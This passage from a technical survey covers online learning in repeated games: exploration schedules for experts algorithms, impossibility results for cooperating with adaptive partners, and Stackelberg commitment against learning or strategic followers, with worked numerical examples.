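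The condition also allows some opponents with unlimited memory. For example, an opponent might react to how often the learner has defected, giving each past round slightly less weight than the round after it. The effect of an old defection then shrinks toward zero but never disappears completely.

The second theorem guarantees that the learner's long-run average is at least maxₑ μₑ with probability 1 against an opponent who is flexible with respect to every expert. Following the best expert from the start would have earned that maximum on average, so policy regret per round against the experts goes to zero. In the proof, the learner explores infinitely often because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so each expert's phases become arbitrarily long and the error c/s^τ vanishes. In the example, the learner ends up averaging 3, but the theorem does not bound how many rounds this takes.

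### How often to explore

In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), de Farias and Megiddo replaced the exploration probability 1/i with a general one and asked how many phases each schedule needs.

De Farias and Megiddo also weakened the flexibility condition. An expert's τ-value is the highest μ for which following the expert for s rounds earns an expected average of at least μ − c/s^τ after any history. The opponent may now treat the expert better after some histories than after others, and the τ-value depends only on the worst history. For a tit-for-tat expert against a tit-for-tat opponent, the τ-value is 1, because the learner may already have led them both into mutual defection. De Farias and Megiddo defend this lower standard by arguing that in some environments any reasonable learner has to make fatal mistakes, so such mistakes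 are not necessarily a fault in the algorithm.

| Schedule | Chance of exploring in phase j | Long-run average payoff | Phases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore, then exploit | 1 at first, then 0 | Within a chosen tolerance of the best τ-value, with a chosen probability | Polynomial |
| Original | 1/j | At least the best τ-value | Exponential |
| Slower decline | 1/j^α, with α between 0 and 1 | At least the best τ-value | Polynomial |
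| Constant | The same in every phase | Within a chosen tolerance of the best τ-value | Polynomial |

"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how the number of phases in the bound grows with the maximum payoff u, the number of experts r and 1/ε, where ε is the tolerance. To match the best τ-value exactly, the learner has to keep exploring forever while the share of phases spent exploring goes to zero. Both declining schedules do this. Under the 1/j schedule, however, the number of explorations grows only logarithmically with the number of phases, which is why the example above took 616 phases to produce three trials.

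Exploring first and exploiting afterwards minimises the paper's upper bound, and the number of phases grows only like r^1.5. But a learner on this schedule will never notice if the opponent changes after the exploration ends. It also has to decide when to stop exploring, and the right time depends on features of the opponent that the learner may be unable to observe.

Exploring at a constant rate lets the learner keep detecting changes, but it causes a small permanent loss. The number of phases in the bound grows like 1/ε⁵, apart from a logarithm, so halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 32. The slower decline with α = ½ has the same exponent. These worst-case figures are very conservative. With two experts, payoffs up to 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, the constant rate in the theorem is less than one exploration in 28,000 phases.

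The paper also considers phases of a fixed length L, because growing phases may take too long to give useful results in practice. The bound then falls short of the best τ-value by c/L^τ, however long the game lasts. For cooperation with tit-for-tat, this gap is 3/L, or 0.3 per round with ten-round phases. The actual loss can be much smaller, since a learner that picks cooperation in consecutive phases loses payoff from the switch only once.

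### Infinitely many experts

The original theorems covered only finitely many experts and gave no rate of convergence. Poland and Hutter (2005) removed both limits in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*. Their algorithm, Follow or Explore, explores in phase t with probability t^(−1/4). Otherwise it follows the expert with the lowest estimated loss so far, after adding random noise and a penalty for complexity.

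Infinitely many experts can't all have equal chances, so each expert i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights sum to at most 1. The learner ignores expert i until phase (1/wᵢ)^16, which keeps the number of active experts finite at any time. Phase t lasts t^(1/16) rounds, rounded down, so phases reach two rounds at phase 65,536 and three at about phase 43 million. Longer phases allow larger losses in a single phase, and the proof works only if these losses grow slowly.

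The learner's loss per round exceeds that of any given expert by an amount that shrinks like T^(−1/10). Ignoring constants, T^(−1/10) is 0.25 after a million rounds and 0.1 after ten billion. Different settings improve the rate to nearly T^(−1/3), or total regret of about T^(2/3), the same order as for fixed blocks, but they make the constant even larger for experts with small weights.

The experts can be all the programs that some universal computer can run, each weighted by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Under the guarantee, the learner then does as well in the long run as any computable strategy. The learner is itself computable if it cuts off each expert's calculation after a growing number of steps. This is hopeless in practice, as Poland and Hutter admit. The learner would not consider a ten-bit program until about phase 10^48, and their own example of a moderately complex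 strategy takes 500 bits.

The comparison is again with how each expert would do in the situation the learner has reached. Poland and Hutter show that this matches the ideal comparison when the best strategy can bring the environment into its best condition within a fixed number of rounds. With tit-for-tat, this takes one round. If the number of rounds needed to repair a mistake grows with the length of the game, even growing phases can be too short.

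In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (2005), Poland and Hutter tested the algorithm with faster-growing phases of about t^0.24 rounds. The learner had 16 experts, one for each rule for choosing an action based on the two players' previous moves. In Prisoner's Dilemma games of 20,000 rounds, it learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and with a harsher opponent that cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row. Two copies of the learner usually ended up defecting against each other.

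They compared it with a Bayesian agent that estimates how the opponent behaves and plans up to eight rounds ahead. This agent learned much faster but never learned to cooperate with the harsher opponent, because in its plans the reward for three cooperative moves was too distant and uncertain to be worth exploring.

The Bayesian agent's results also depended on how it set its planning horizon. In one version, it looked eight rounds ahead in every round, so each plan ended a round later than the last. It sometimes began a promising sequence of moves and then abandoned it because a different sequence looked better over the new horizon. In the other version, it looked eight rounds ahead, then seven, and so on down to two before starting again, so the plans in each cycle ended in the same round. This version always did better. Strotz's consumer abandons plans because the relative weights of future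 dates change, and the moving end date had a similar effect here. A shared end date made the agent more consistent, although nothing bound it to its plan.

### When the opponent's memory is unknown

Fixed phases can fail completely if they are too short. The opponent from the earlier example starts cooperating only after twenty cooperative moves in a row, so isolated trials of ten rounds never get it to cooperate, while a single trial of 74 rounds does.

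The Strategic Experts Algorithm is certain to outlast this opponent's patience eventually, but slowly. The first twenty trials of cooperation earn nothing, and they still count in cooperation's record. If each trial comes between phases of defection, cooperation does not overtake defection until the 47th trial. If the algorithm explores with probability 1/i in phase i, the expected number of trials reaches 47 only at about phase 10^41. With probability 1/√i, it takes about 2,300 phases and 2.6 million rounds, still far longer than a learner that happened to choose 74 would need.

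Fixed blocks also work when the memory bound m is unknown if the learner knows the horizon T, because a block length of order T^(1/3) exceeds any given m once T is large enough. A learner that knows neither m nor T can restart the block algorithm with longer blocks each time the number of rounds played doubles. This keeps regret at order T^(2/3) and multiplies the leading term by at most about 2.7.

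So an unknown memory is a reason to let commitments lengthen, but it does not by itself favour the Strategic Experts Algorithm over blocks. The two methods also rely on different assumptions. Arora and colleagues complain that de Farias and Megiddo abandon the usual notion of regret and assume the learner can learn an action's true value at any point in the game by repeating it long enough. An opponent who cooperates for half a million rounds and then defects for half a million, whatever the learner does, violates this assumption. The block guarantee still holds against that opponent, because it has no memory of the learner's actions.

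But the memory bound excludes opponents that growing phases can handle. Suppose an opponent responds to a defection by defecting, and after each later round has a one in ten chance of returning to cooperation. Its punishment can then last longer than any fixed m. The opponent is still flexible, because steady cooperation averages 3 in the long run from any starting point, and steady defection averages about 1.4.

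Another approach to unknown memory m is to let the learner choose among several block lengths as it goes. *Linear Bandits with Memory* (2023) does this for a problem in which recent actions raise or lower the payoff from the next one. Each block is a cycle of actions that the learner repeats. When m is known, the paper sets the cycle length by formula and proves regret of order T^(3/4) against the best possible sequence of actions. Otherwise, the learner treats each candidate setting as a separate learning algorithm and switches between them based on their results.

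Growing phases work best when the opponent's way of responding never changes. Under the doubling schedule in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, memory adds only about mH log T to policy regret, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Over a million episodes, log T is about 14. The corresponding term for fixed blocks of 74 rounds is 13,500m over a million rounds, although the two settings differ too much for an exact comparison. However, the doubling learner has to know m, or an upper bound on it, to set the length of its warm-ups.

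## Partners against whom no schedule of commitments works

Growing phases eventually become long enough for a partner who responds only after a fixed number of cooperative moves in a row, however large, but they may never become long enough for a partner whose demands grow as the game goes on. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that for any learning algorithm there is a partner of this kind who defeats it, even though the partner forgives every mistake.

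Their measure, adaptive regret, is policy regret per round as the game goes on for ever.

### Partners who always forgive

Write V(e | h) for the long-run average payoff that the learner can expect if, after history h, it follows expert e for ever. A partner is open-ended if each expert e has a value μₑ such that

V(e | h) = μₑ for every history h.

Under the definition, the learner can get an expert's full long-run value by following that expert permanently, whatever it has done so far. This excludes partners who punish a single mistake forever, so the theorem does not depend on them.

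Flexibility, the condition behind growing phases, is stricter than open-endedness because it requires the same error bound, c/s^τ after s rounds, to hold after every history. If a hundred rounds are enough to judge an expert at the start of the game, they are also enough a million rounds later. With an open-ended partner, the average converges after every history, but there is no limit on how long this takes. A partner could require ten times as many rounds after each change of course and still be open-ended.

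### Fictitious play

Some natural ways of learning are open-ended but not flexible. One is fictitious play, in which a player counts how often the other player has chosen each action since the game began and plays the best reply to those frequencies.

Loftin and Oliehoek use a game in which both players get 2 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. The partner also has a safe action, which gives both players 1 whatever the learner does. Suppose the learner plays its first action for n rounds and then switches to its second. The second action does not lead in the partner's count until the learner has played it more than n times. The learner gets 0 a round during this wait and 2 a round afterwards.

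| Rounds of the first action | Rounds of the second before the partner switches | Average from the second action over 100 rounds | Over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0 | 1.80 |
| 100,000 | 100,001 | 0 | 0 |

The long-run average is 2 in every row, as open-endedness requires, but no c and τ satisfy the flexibility condition. After n/2 rounds of the second action, the average is still 0, 2 below its long-run value, while the permitted error c/(n/2)^τ shrinks towards zero as n grows. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that, with fixed actions as the experts, fictitious play is open-ended in every repeated game with finitely many actions where all players receive the same payoff.

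A partner like this can trap a learner that uses growing phases. Suppose both players get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. A partner using fictitious play switches to A once A makes up more than a third of the learner's past moves. If the Strategic Experts Algorithm happens to start with a run of B, its short trials of A earn nothing, so it goes back to B. After a million rounds of B, it would have to play A for more than 500,000 rounds to make the partner switch, but even its phases of B are only about 1,400 rounds long by then. Exploration takes up a shrinking share of the game, so the learner can stay at 1 a round for ever.

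A learner that knows the payoffs can easily beat fictitious play by playing A from the start, so the theorem needs partners designed to defeat a particular learner.

### Why every learner fails against some partner

The proof uses a game with N actions, in which the learner gets 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. There are N experts, each of which always plays a different action. Against a partner who chooses at random, every action earns 1/N on average, so the learner finds out nothing about which is best.

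Some learners always settle on one action eventually. Against a partner that plays at random forever, such a learner has settled by some round K with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ can be as small as we like. At least one action *a* is its final choice with probability at most 1/N. The partner in the proof plays at random until round K. After that, it plays *a* whenever the learner played *a* in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. Whatever the history, *a* has a long-run value of 1 and every other action has a value of 1/N, so the partner is open-ended. But a learner that has settled on another action still faces only random play, so it stays with that action. The learner's regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ.

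For example, a learner might try each of ten actions for a hundred rounds and then keep the one with the best record. The partner plays at random for all thousand rounds, so the records differ only by luck, and each action has a one in ten chance of being kept. The learner ends up averaging 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, while the neglected action would have earned 1.

A learner that never stops exploring avoids this mistake, but its partner can predict when the learner will switch actions. In slides on the paper, Loftin and Oliehoek illustrate this with the game that has a safe action. A partner that predicts the learner will hold its first action for n rounds plays safe for n + 1 rounds, then cooperates only if the learner has not switched. Against a learner with a fixed schedule of 74-round blocks, the partner would play safe for 75 rounds.

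Randomising the schedule does not help. In the N-action game, each time the learner changes action, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly changed again. The partner starts to match the learner's action only if the learner is still holding it after this wait. The partner makes each wait long enough that the learner has a chance of at most δ/2 of outlasting the first, δ/4 the second, δ/8 the third, and so on, so the chance that the learner ever outlasts a wait is at most δ.

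Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin after every 74 rounds to choose between two actions. With δ at 0.01, the partner at first responds only after the learner has held an action for eight blocks, or 592 rounds, and each change of action adds another 74 rounds to the wait. After a hundred changes, the learner would have to hold an action for 7,992 rounds to see any response. Holding either action for ever would give an average payoff of 1, so this partner is open-ended too. Yet the learner has a 99 per cent chance of seeing only random play, and its average payoff is at most 0.51. For N actions, the regret of a learner that never settles on one is at least (N − 1)/N − δ.

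The first kind of learner fails because it commits permanently to what is probably the wrong action, and the second fails because its commitments are all temporary and the partner outlasts each one.

A learner could also decide by chance whether it will ever settle. Let p be the probability that it keeps switching for ever against a random partner, and let x = (N − 2)/N − δ. The partner designed for learners that settle gives it a regret of at least x − p, and the one designed for learners that keep exploring gives it at least px. The learner does best to make these equal by setting p = x/(1 + x), which leaves a regret of at least x²/(1 + x). This is never less than x²/2, which gives the bound in the theorem:

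regret ≥ ½[(N − 2)/N − δ]², for N ≥ 3 and 0 < δ < (N − 2)/N.

| Actions N | Learners that settle | Learners that never settle | Any learner, bound in the theorem | Any learner, x²/(1 + x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

The figures are the limits as δ goes to 0. The best expert averages 1, so with a hundred actions some open-ended partner holds the learner to an average of about 0.52 or less. The general bound approaches one half rather than 1 because a learner that chooses at random has some protection against both partners.

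A computer could play the partner who defeats learners that never settle by simulating the learning algorithm further and further ahead until a switch became likely enough. According to Loftin and Oliehoek, this partner is enough to defeat both the Strategic Experts Algorithm and Follow or Explore. With a learner that may or may not settle, the simulation might never reach the required probability, so the partner's strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner has no regret against every computable open-ended partner.

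### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem shows that no learner has a regret guarantee that holds against every open-ended partner. The partner that defeats a learner depends on the learning algorithm, and no single partner defeats them all, because a learner that always plays the best action against a given partner has no regret. The partner knows the whole algorithm except for its random draws, so announcing each commitment in advance would tell the partner little it could not already predict.

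A learner can also succeed if the patience its partner requires grows slowly. Loftin and Oliehoek note that Poland and Hutter's Follow or Explore has no regret if the number of rounds needed to evaluate an expert grows more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds already played. The fourth root of a million is about 32, whereas a partner using fictitious play may require a million rounds of a new action after a million rounds of the old one.

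In principle, a learner can handle even this faster growth if it knows the growth's limit. Suppose a partner never requires more rounds than the players have already played. The learner could try each action in a single trial, a hundred times as long as all the play before it, and then keep the best action. Ignoring random noise, it would come within 0.02 of the best action's value. But with ten actions, the trials would take more than 10²⁰ rounds.

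The lower bound still applies under Loftin and Oliehoek's open-ended regret. Like de Farias and Megiddo's τ-values, this benchmark is based on what each expert could still earn after the worst possible history. But an expert's value against an open-ended partner is the same after every history, so using it makes no difference here.

### Partners who forget

One way to recover a guarantee is to assume that the distant past stops mattering. Liu and colleagues adopt adaptive regret as the special case of their measure in which the players' memories are unrestricted. They prove that an opponent with perfect recall can make regret linear, even if it looks back only one round.

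In their example, the opponent's first move determines whether in round 2 it copies the learner's first action or does the opposite. From round 3 onwards, it repeats its own last move. The opponent knows the learner's probabilities, so it can choose the rule that makes it defect with probability at least one half. The learner then averages at most 2.5 a round, although one of the two fixed actions would have earned at least 3. This opponent is not open-ended, because nothing the learner does after round 1 affects its moves. It needs only one round of memory because its own moves carry the information forward.

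Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the opponent's memory fades exponentially. If two histories share their last L rounds, the opponent's probability of choosing any given action after one is at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)) times its probability after the other, where γ is now the rate at which memory fades. They show that regret can then be sublinear if the comparison strategy has the same kind of memory and changes slowly. Their proof assumes a procedure that solves hard optimisation problems.

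For a simpler algorithm, they bound a weaker measure, based on changing the learner's strategy in only one round at a time. With two players, that theorem requires γ to be at most 1/8, which is very restrictive. An action's probability can then differ by a factor of at most 8/7 between two histories, even if they have nothing in common (L = 0), so a tit-for-tat player would have to make the wrong move at least 7 times in 15. Another of their algorithms allows any fixed rate of random moves, however small, but requires opponents with bounded memory who change their strategies slowly.

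The guarantees Nguyen-Tang and Arora proved for Markov games, and the later ones in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, also rely on the opponent having limited or fading memory. In all these results, the time the opponent needs to adjust does not grow with the length of the game. None of them covers fictitious play, which weights all past moves equally.

### Partners who adapt for a reason

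The partners in the impossibility proof behave strangely for collaborators. If they share the learner's payoff, they too get only 1/N a round while they wait, although they can predict the learner well enough to do better. Loftin and Oliehoek ignore the partner's payoff in the proof, and suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts only when it has a reason to.

They propose two versions of this assumption. In the first, called computational rationality, the partner has beliefs about the learner's strategy and uses the simplest program among the best replies to those beliefs. If the partner is certain that the learner will always play the first action, it has no reason to include a punishment for playing the second. If it thinks the two actions are equally likely, it may do better with a more complicated program that adapts to the learner.

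The second version uses a cognitive hierarchy. Players at level 0 do not adapt, and players at higher levels, up to a set maximum, choose best replies to their beliefs about players at lower levels. This version allows partners with long memories but might exclude strategies that are not a best reply to anything a learner could plausibly do. The paper gives no learning algorithm with a guarantee under either version.

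*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek, 2023) replaced these ideas with two requirements that are easier to test. A class of agents is socially intelligent if each member has low regret against any partner and any two members do well together. Regret is either external regret or how much less the agent earned than fictitious play would have, with the partner's actual moves held fixed. Two members do well together if they earn about as much as in some equilibrium of the one-round game that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

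In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, so two players who always defect count as socially intelligent under the model. The model suits games where the players' main problem is agreeing on an equilibrium, and is less useful where they need repetition to sustain cooperation.

One existing agent of this kind commits to its part in an agreed equilibrium until its regret passes a threshold fixed in advance, then uses fictitious play for the rest of the game. In a game of 10,000 rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, a threshold of about 690 keeps the chance that two of these agents abandon the agreement by accident below 1 per cent.

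An outsider still has a problem, because members of a class could agree to begin with a secret sequence of moves and switch to some other low-regret strategy if their partner gets it wrong. A universal cooperator would therefore have to cooperate with every low-regret learner, including those that do not try to coordinate.

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, proved that requiring members to do well together and to have low regret against outsiders is not enough for a newcomer with no other information. They therefore let the newcomer study records of members playing each other, including what each player wanted. Without the low-regret requirement, the impossibility result of 2022 still applies, and the newcomer has to learn the opening code exactly, from 1,024 possibilities if the code has five rounds and two actions.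 If members have low regret but need not do well together, even unlimited records may not help, because the members may have reached only poor outcomes.

If both requirements hold, the newcomer can copy a member's recorded behaviour for the first few rounds and then commit to a strategy. To choose it, the newcomer uses the resulting play to work out a mixture of strategies that would serve its partner at least as well, then draws one strategy from the mixture and keeps it for the rest of the game. A partner with low regret has to find a good reply to that strategy. The guarantee covers the partner's payoff, on the argument that in practical cooperation, outcomes that are good for the partner will usually be good for the newcomer too.

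The amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the imitation, not with the length of the whole game. With two actions and two possible sets of preferences, it takes about 36 million recorded games to bring the bound on the error from five rounds of imitation down to 0.1, and about 220 billion for ten rounds. After the imitation, the newcomer needs no further records, because its partner does the remaining learning.

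## Committing as the leader against a follower who learns or plans ahead

The partners in the impossibility proof were designed only to defeat a particular learner. A follower that pursues its own payoff is easier to predict, and a leader can exploit this by committing to a strategy before the follower responds. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who described it in 1934. In the cases below, only the leader can commit.

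### What commitment is worth in one game

In this game, each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Top earns the leader 1 more than Bottom whatever the follower does, so a leader who hasn't committed plays Top. The follower expects this and plays Left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Bottom, the follower does best with Right, and the leader gets 3.

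The leader can do better still by committing to a mixture, playing Bottom with probability q and Top otherwise. The follower expects 1 − q from Left and q from Right, so it prefers Right when q is above ½ and is indifferent at ½. When the follower plays Right, the leader gets 4(1 − q) + 3q = 4 − q. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader does best at q = ½, where it gets 3.5. Even if the follower doesn't, the leader can get 3.49 by playing Bottom 51 per cent of the time.

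Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, define the Stackelberg value V as the leader's payoff per round from the best such commitment, assuming the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Stackelberg regret over T rounds is VT minus what the leader earned. Like policy regret, it accounts for how the follower would have responded to the alternative. Minimising external regret would again lower the leader's payoff. A leader who plays the even mixture against a follower who plays Right has external regret of half a point a round, because Top would have earned 4 against the same moves. If the leader returns to Top to remove that regret, the follower changes its move and the leader earns only 2 a round.

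If the follower sees the leader's mixture before each move and cares only about the current round, the leader can commit for one round at a time and lose nothing. The length of the commitment matters when the follower has to infer the mixture from past play, adapts slowly, or thinks about later rounds.

### Mixtures that the follower sees only through play

In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a follower who knows the leader has committed to some mixture but has seen only N moves drawn from it. The follower plays the best response to the observed frequencies.

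This makes the even mixture a poor commitment in the game above. If N is odd, then half the time the follower has seen Top more often than Bottom, so it plays Left and the leader averages 1.5. The other half of the time, the leader averages 3.5. The overall average is 2.5 however long the follower watches, which is less than the leader would get from always playing Bottom. Muthukumar and Sahai proved that such a loss persists as N grows whenever a leader with two actions has a mixed Stackelberg commitment at which its payoff jumps.

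The leader can fix this by committing to a strategy slightly inside the region where the follower gives the desired response. In this example, the leader plays Bottom more than half the time, so the follower rarely sees a majority of Top.

| Moves observed | Even mixture | Best probability of Bottom | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.5 | 0.77 | 3.18 |
| 101 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 3.37 |
| 10,001 | 2.5 | 0.516 | 3.48 |

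Committing to a mixture therefore has to last a while before it is worth much more than committing to Bottom alone, which earns 3 after a single observation. Muthukumar and Sahai give a general construction whose shortfall from the Stackelberg value shrinks at a rate of nearly 1/√N. In simulated security games with five targets, the unadjusted Stackelberg commitment did much worse than the adjusted one, even for large N.

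The leader can also gain when the follower misjudges its commitment. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, any mistake by the follower helps the leader. One of their examples has a Stackelberg value of ½, but the leader averages ¾ against a follower who has seen only one move. They proved that such gains over the Stackelberg value are at most of order 1/√N when the follower has seen N moves, so the leader gains little by obscuring a commitment that the follower has watched for a long time.

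### Learning what to commit to

So far, we have assumed that the leader knows the follower switches to Right at one half. If the leader does not know this, but the follower plays its best response in every round, the leader can find the switching point by trying a mixture each round, seeing the reply and halving the remaining range. After ten rounds, it knows the switching point to within 0.001.

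The problem is harder when followers differ. Balcan, Blum and colleagues studied it in 2015 for a defender who commits each day to a random allocation of guards over n targets, without knowing which of k types of attacker will arrive. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) summarises their method. The defender's mixtures divide into regions within which each type's best response stays the same. The defender's payoff changes linearly within a region, so only the corners of the regions are worth considering. In the game above, these are the mixtures with q equal to 0, ½ or 1. A standard learning algorithm can then choose among the corners, with average regret of order √(n²k log(nk)/T) over T days. With five targets and three types, that is about 0.014 a day over a million days, ignoring constants.

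Total regret here grows like √T, more slowly than the T^(2/3) of fixed blocks. Each attacker responds only to today's commitment, so the defender can change course every day without penalty. Computation is difficult because the number of corners can be exponential. *Learning in Auctions* offers a fast algorithm for a defender who can already compute the best commitment against a known mix of attackers, but the general problem is NP-hard.

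*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Personnat, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to many followers at once. The leader knows what each type of follower wants but not how common the types are. If it learns the followers' types after each round, its regret is at most of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of leader actions and T is the number of rounds. This bound holds for any number of followers. If the leader sees only the followers' actions, the bound is much larger. With two leader actions and ten followers, each with two actions and three possible types, the two bounds are about 1,400 and 170,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

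All these results assume that the leader knows the payoffs of every possible type. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and shows that a leader who sees only the follower's actions then cannot learn efficiently in the worst case. The paper constructs a large family of games, each with its own small region of commitments in which the leader earns anything. Commitments outside these regions produce the same feedback in every game, so the leader can only try commitments until one falls in the right region. With b-bit payoffs, the leader's regret can reach the order of 2^(2b), or about 10¹⁹ for b = 32.

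If the leader also learns each follower's type after the round, regret of about √T is possible again. In each epoch, the algorithm of Bollini and colleagues estimates how common the types are, maps their best responses, and discards commitments that fall too far short of the best. It then halves its tolerance, which makes the next epoch's estimation step about four times as long. Like a learner with growing phases, it keeps its later choices for longer, but by then it has discarded the bad ones.

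### A follower who plans ahead

A follower who expects to meet the leader again may not answer honestly. Suppose the leader is searching for the switching point in the 2×2 game and tries q = 0.75. An honest follower plays Right and gets 0.75. If it plays Left, it gets only 0.25, but the leader concludes that the switching point is above 0.75. If the follower is honest from then on, the leader settles just above 0.75, where the follower gets about 0.75 a round instead of 0.5 and the leader gets about 3.25 instead of 3.5.

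This lie lowers the follower's payoff by 0.5 once and raises it by 0.25 in every later round. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the total discounted gain is 2.25 if the leader reacts at once. If the leader waits 16 rounds before acting on any answer, the gain is only 0.46, so the follower does better to be honest.

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this into a general method. They call the leader's policy D-delayed if the follower's action in one round cannot influence the leader until D rounds later. Suppose the follower's payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Whatever it can gain by misleading the leader, it gains from round D onwards, so the discounted total is at most

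γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ).

A rational follower will give up at most ε = γ^D/(1 − γ) today. Its action is therefore an ε-best response, meaning that its payoff today is within ε of the best available.

For γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, the delay must satisfy 0.9^D ≤ 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. This gives D ≥ ln 1000/(−ln 0.9) = 6.908/0.1054 = 65.6, so 66 rounds are enough. The formula that Haghtalab and colleagues state is

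D = ⌈(1/(1 − γ)) ln(1/((1 − γ)ε))⌉,

which gives 10 × 6.908 = 69.1, or 70 rounds after rounding up. It is slightly longer because it replaces −ln γ with the smaller number 1 − γ. Both delays meet the tolerance.

With a tolerance of 0.01, the follower may still lie when doing so reduces its payoff only slightly. In the 2×2 game, the wrong answer lowers the follower's payoff by |2q − 1|, so it may lie when q is between 0.495 and 0.505. The leader's estimate of the switching point can therefore be off by 0.005. If the leader adds 0.01 to the estimate as a margin, it still gets at least about 3.48 a round.

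The simplest way to create the delay is to hold each strategy for D rounds and use only the follower's response in the first round. Arora and colleagues also use fixed blocks, but their learner can ignore the start of each block. Here the first response is the most reliable, because later ones come too close to the leader's next decision.

Holding a bad trial strategy for 66 rounds is wasteful, so the leader does better to try it for one round and play the best strategy found so far for the rest of the delay. In security games with n targets, the leader's regret is then of order n(log T + 1/(1 − γ)), up to further logarithmic factors. A leader who does not know γ can run several searches side by side, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. An impatient follower answers even the quick searches honestly, but a patient one may corrupt them, so the leader relies on the quickest searches whose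 results agree with those of all the slower ones. In security games, this multiplies the part of the regret due to the follower's patience by about log T.

The required delay grows with the follower's patience. For the same tolerance, it is 917 rounds when γ is 0.99 and about 11,500 when γ is 0.999, and it grows without bound as γ approaches 1. The leader must also commit to reacting slowly, because a leader who has just learned something useful will want to use it immediately. Economists call the resulting problem the ratchet effect, in which a worker holds back to avoid being given a harder target later.

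Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, object that Haghtalab and colleagues make the follower less strategic than the leader by assuming that the follower discounts the future more. They instead assume that both discount equally. For a seller facing one buyer with a fixed private valuation, an older result then implies that the seller can't benefit from learning, because no pricing policy beats offering the best single-round price in every round, even if the seller can commit to the whole policy in advance.

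They argue that pricing is a special case. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that the leader can gain from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types increases. Computing the best policy is NP-hard, but in their simulations the leader did well by learning during the first few rounds and then exploiting what it had learned. Their finding concerns averages over games, and they give no regret bound for any particular game.

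A leader can also remove the follower's incentive to mislead by never reacting to what the follower does. Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, illustrate this with a drug company that designs a trial for each new drug and a regulator that approves or rejects it. Suppose a third of drugs are good, and the regulator wants to approve only those. With a fully informative trial, a third of drugs are approved. If the company commits to a trial that every good drug and half of the bad ones pass, a drug that passes is as likely to be good as bad, so the regulator may as well approve it, and the approval rate rises to two thirds.

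In the repeated version, neither side knows in advance how common good drugs are. The company bases each trial on the quality of earlier drugs and ignores the regulator's decisions. The regulator's external regret and policy regret are then the same, so the regulator has no reason to behave strategically. This works because both sides eventually observe each drug's quality. In a security game, however, the defender's only source of information is the attacker's behaviour, so the defender eventually has to react to it.

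### Waiting for the follower to adapt

Some followers need time to adjust but are not strategic. *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments* (Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues, 2023) proposes an algorithm for this case, Hierarchical learning with Commitments (Hi-C). Each strategy is a list of numbers, such as the parameters of a neural network, and the leader does not know the follower's payoffs.

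In each step, the leader moves every number in its strategy up or down by a small random amount and commits to the altered strategy for k rounds. It then uses its payoff against the follower's latest strategy to adjust the original strategy. Over many steps, this moves the strategy in the direction that raises the leader's payoff after the follower has adapted.

Waiting can raise the leader's payoff. In a small example, the leader picks a number x and earns y − x²/2, while the follower picks y and wants it to equal x. If the leader takes y as given, raising x above 0 only lowers its payoff, so both numbers drift to 0 and the leader earns 0. If the leader anticipates that y will follow x, it chooses x = 1 and earns 0.5.

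Suppose the follower closes half the gap between y and x in each round. A leader that holds each trial strategy for one round sees only half the follower's response, and on average settles at x = 0.5, where it earns 0.375. If it holds each one for three rounds, it settles at 0.875 and earns 0.492, and with ten rounds it earns almost the full 0.5. To reach the optimum exactly, it has to lengthen its commitments over time.

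Loftin and colleagues prove that Hi-C converges to a local version of the Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower approaches its best response fast enough for the schedule of commitments. They derive a suitable schedule for followers whose payoff has a single well-defined peak. The guarantee is only local, so the leader may miss a better strategy elsewhere. If both players have the same payoff function, commitment does not change the local equilibria.

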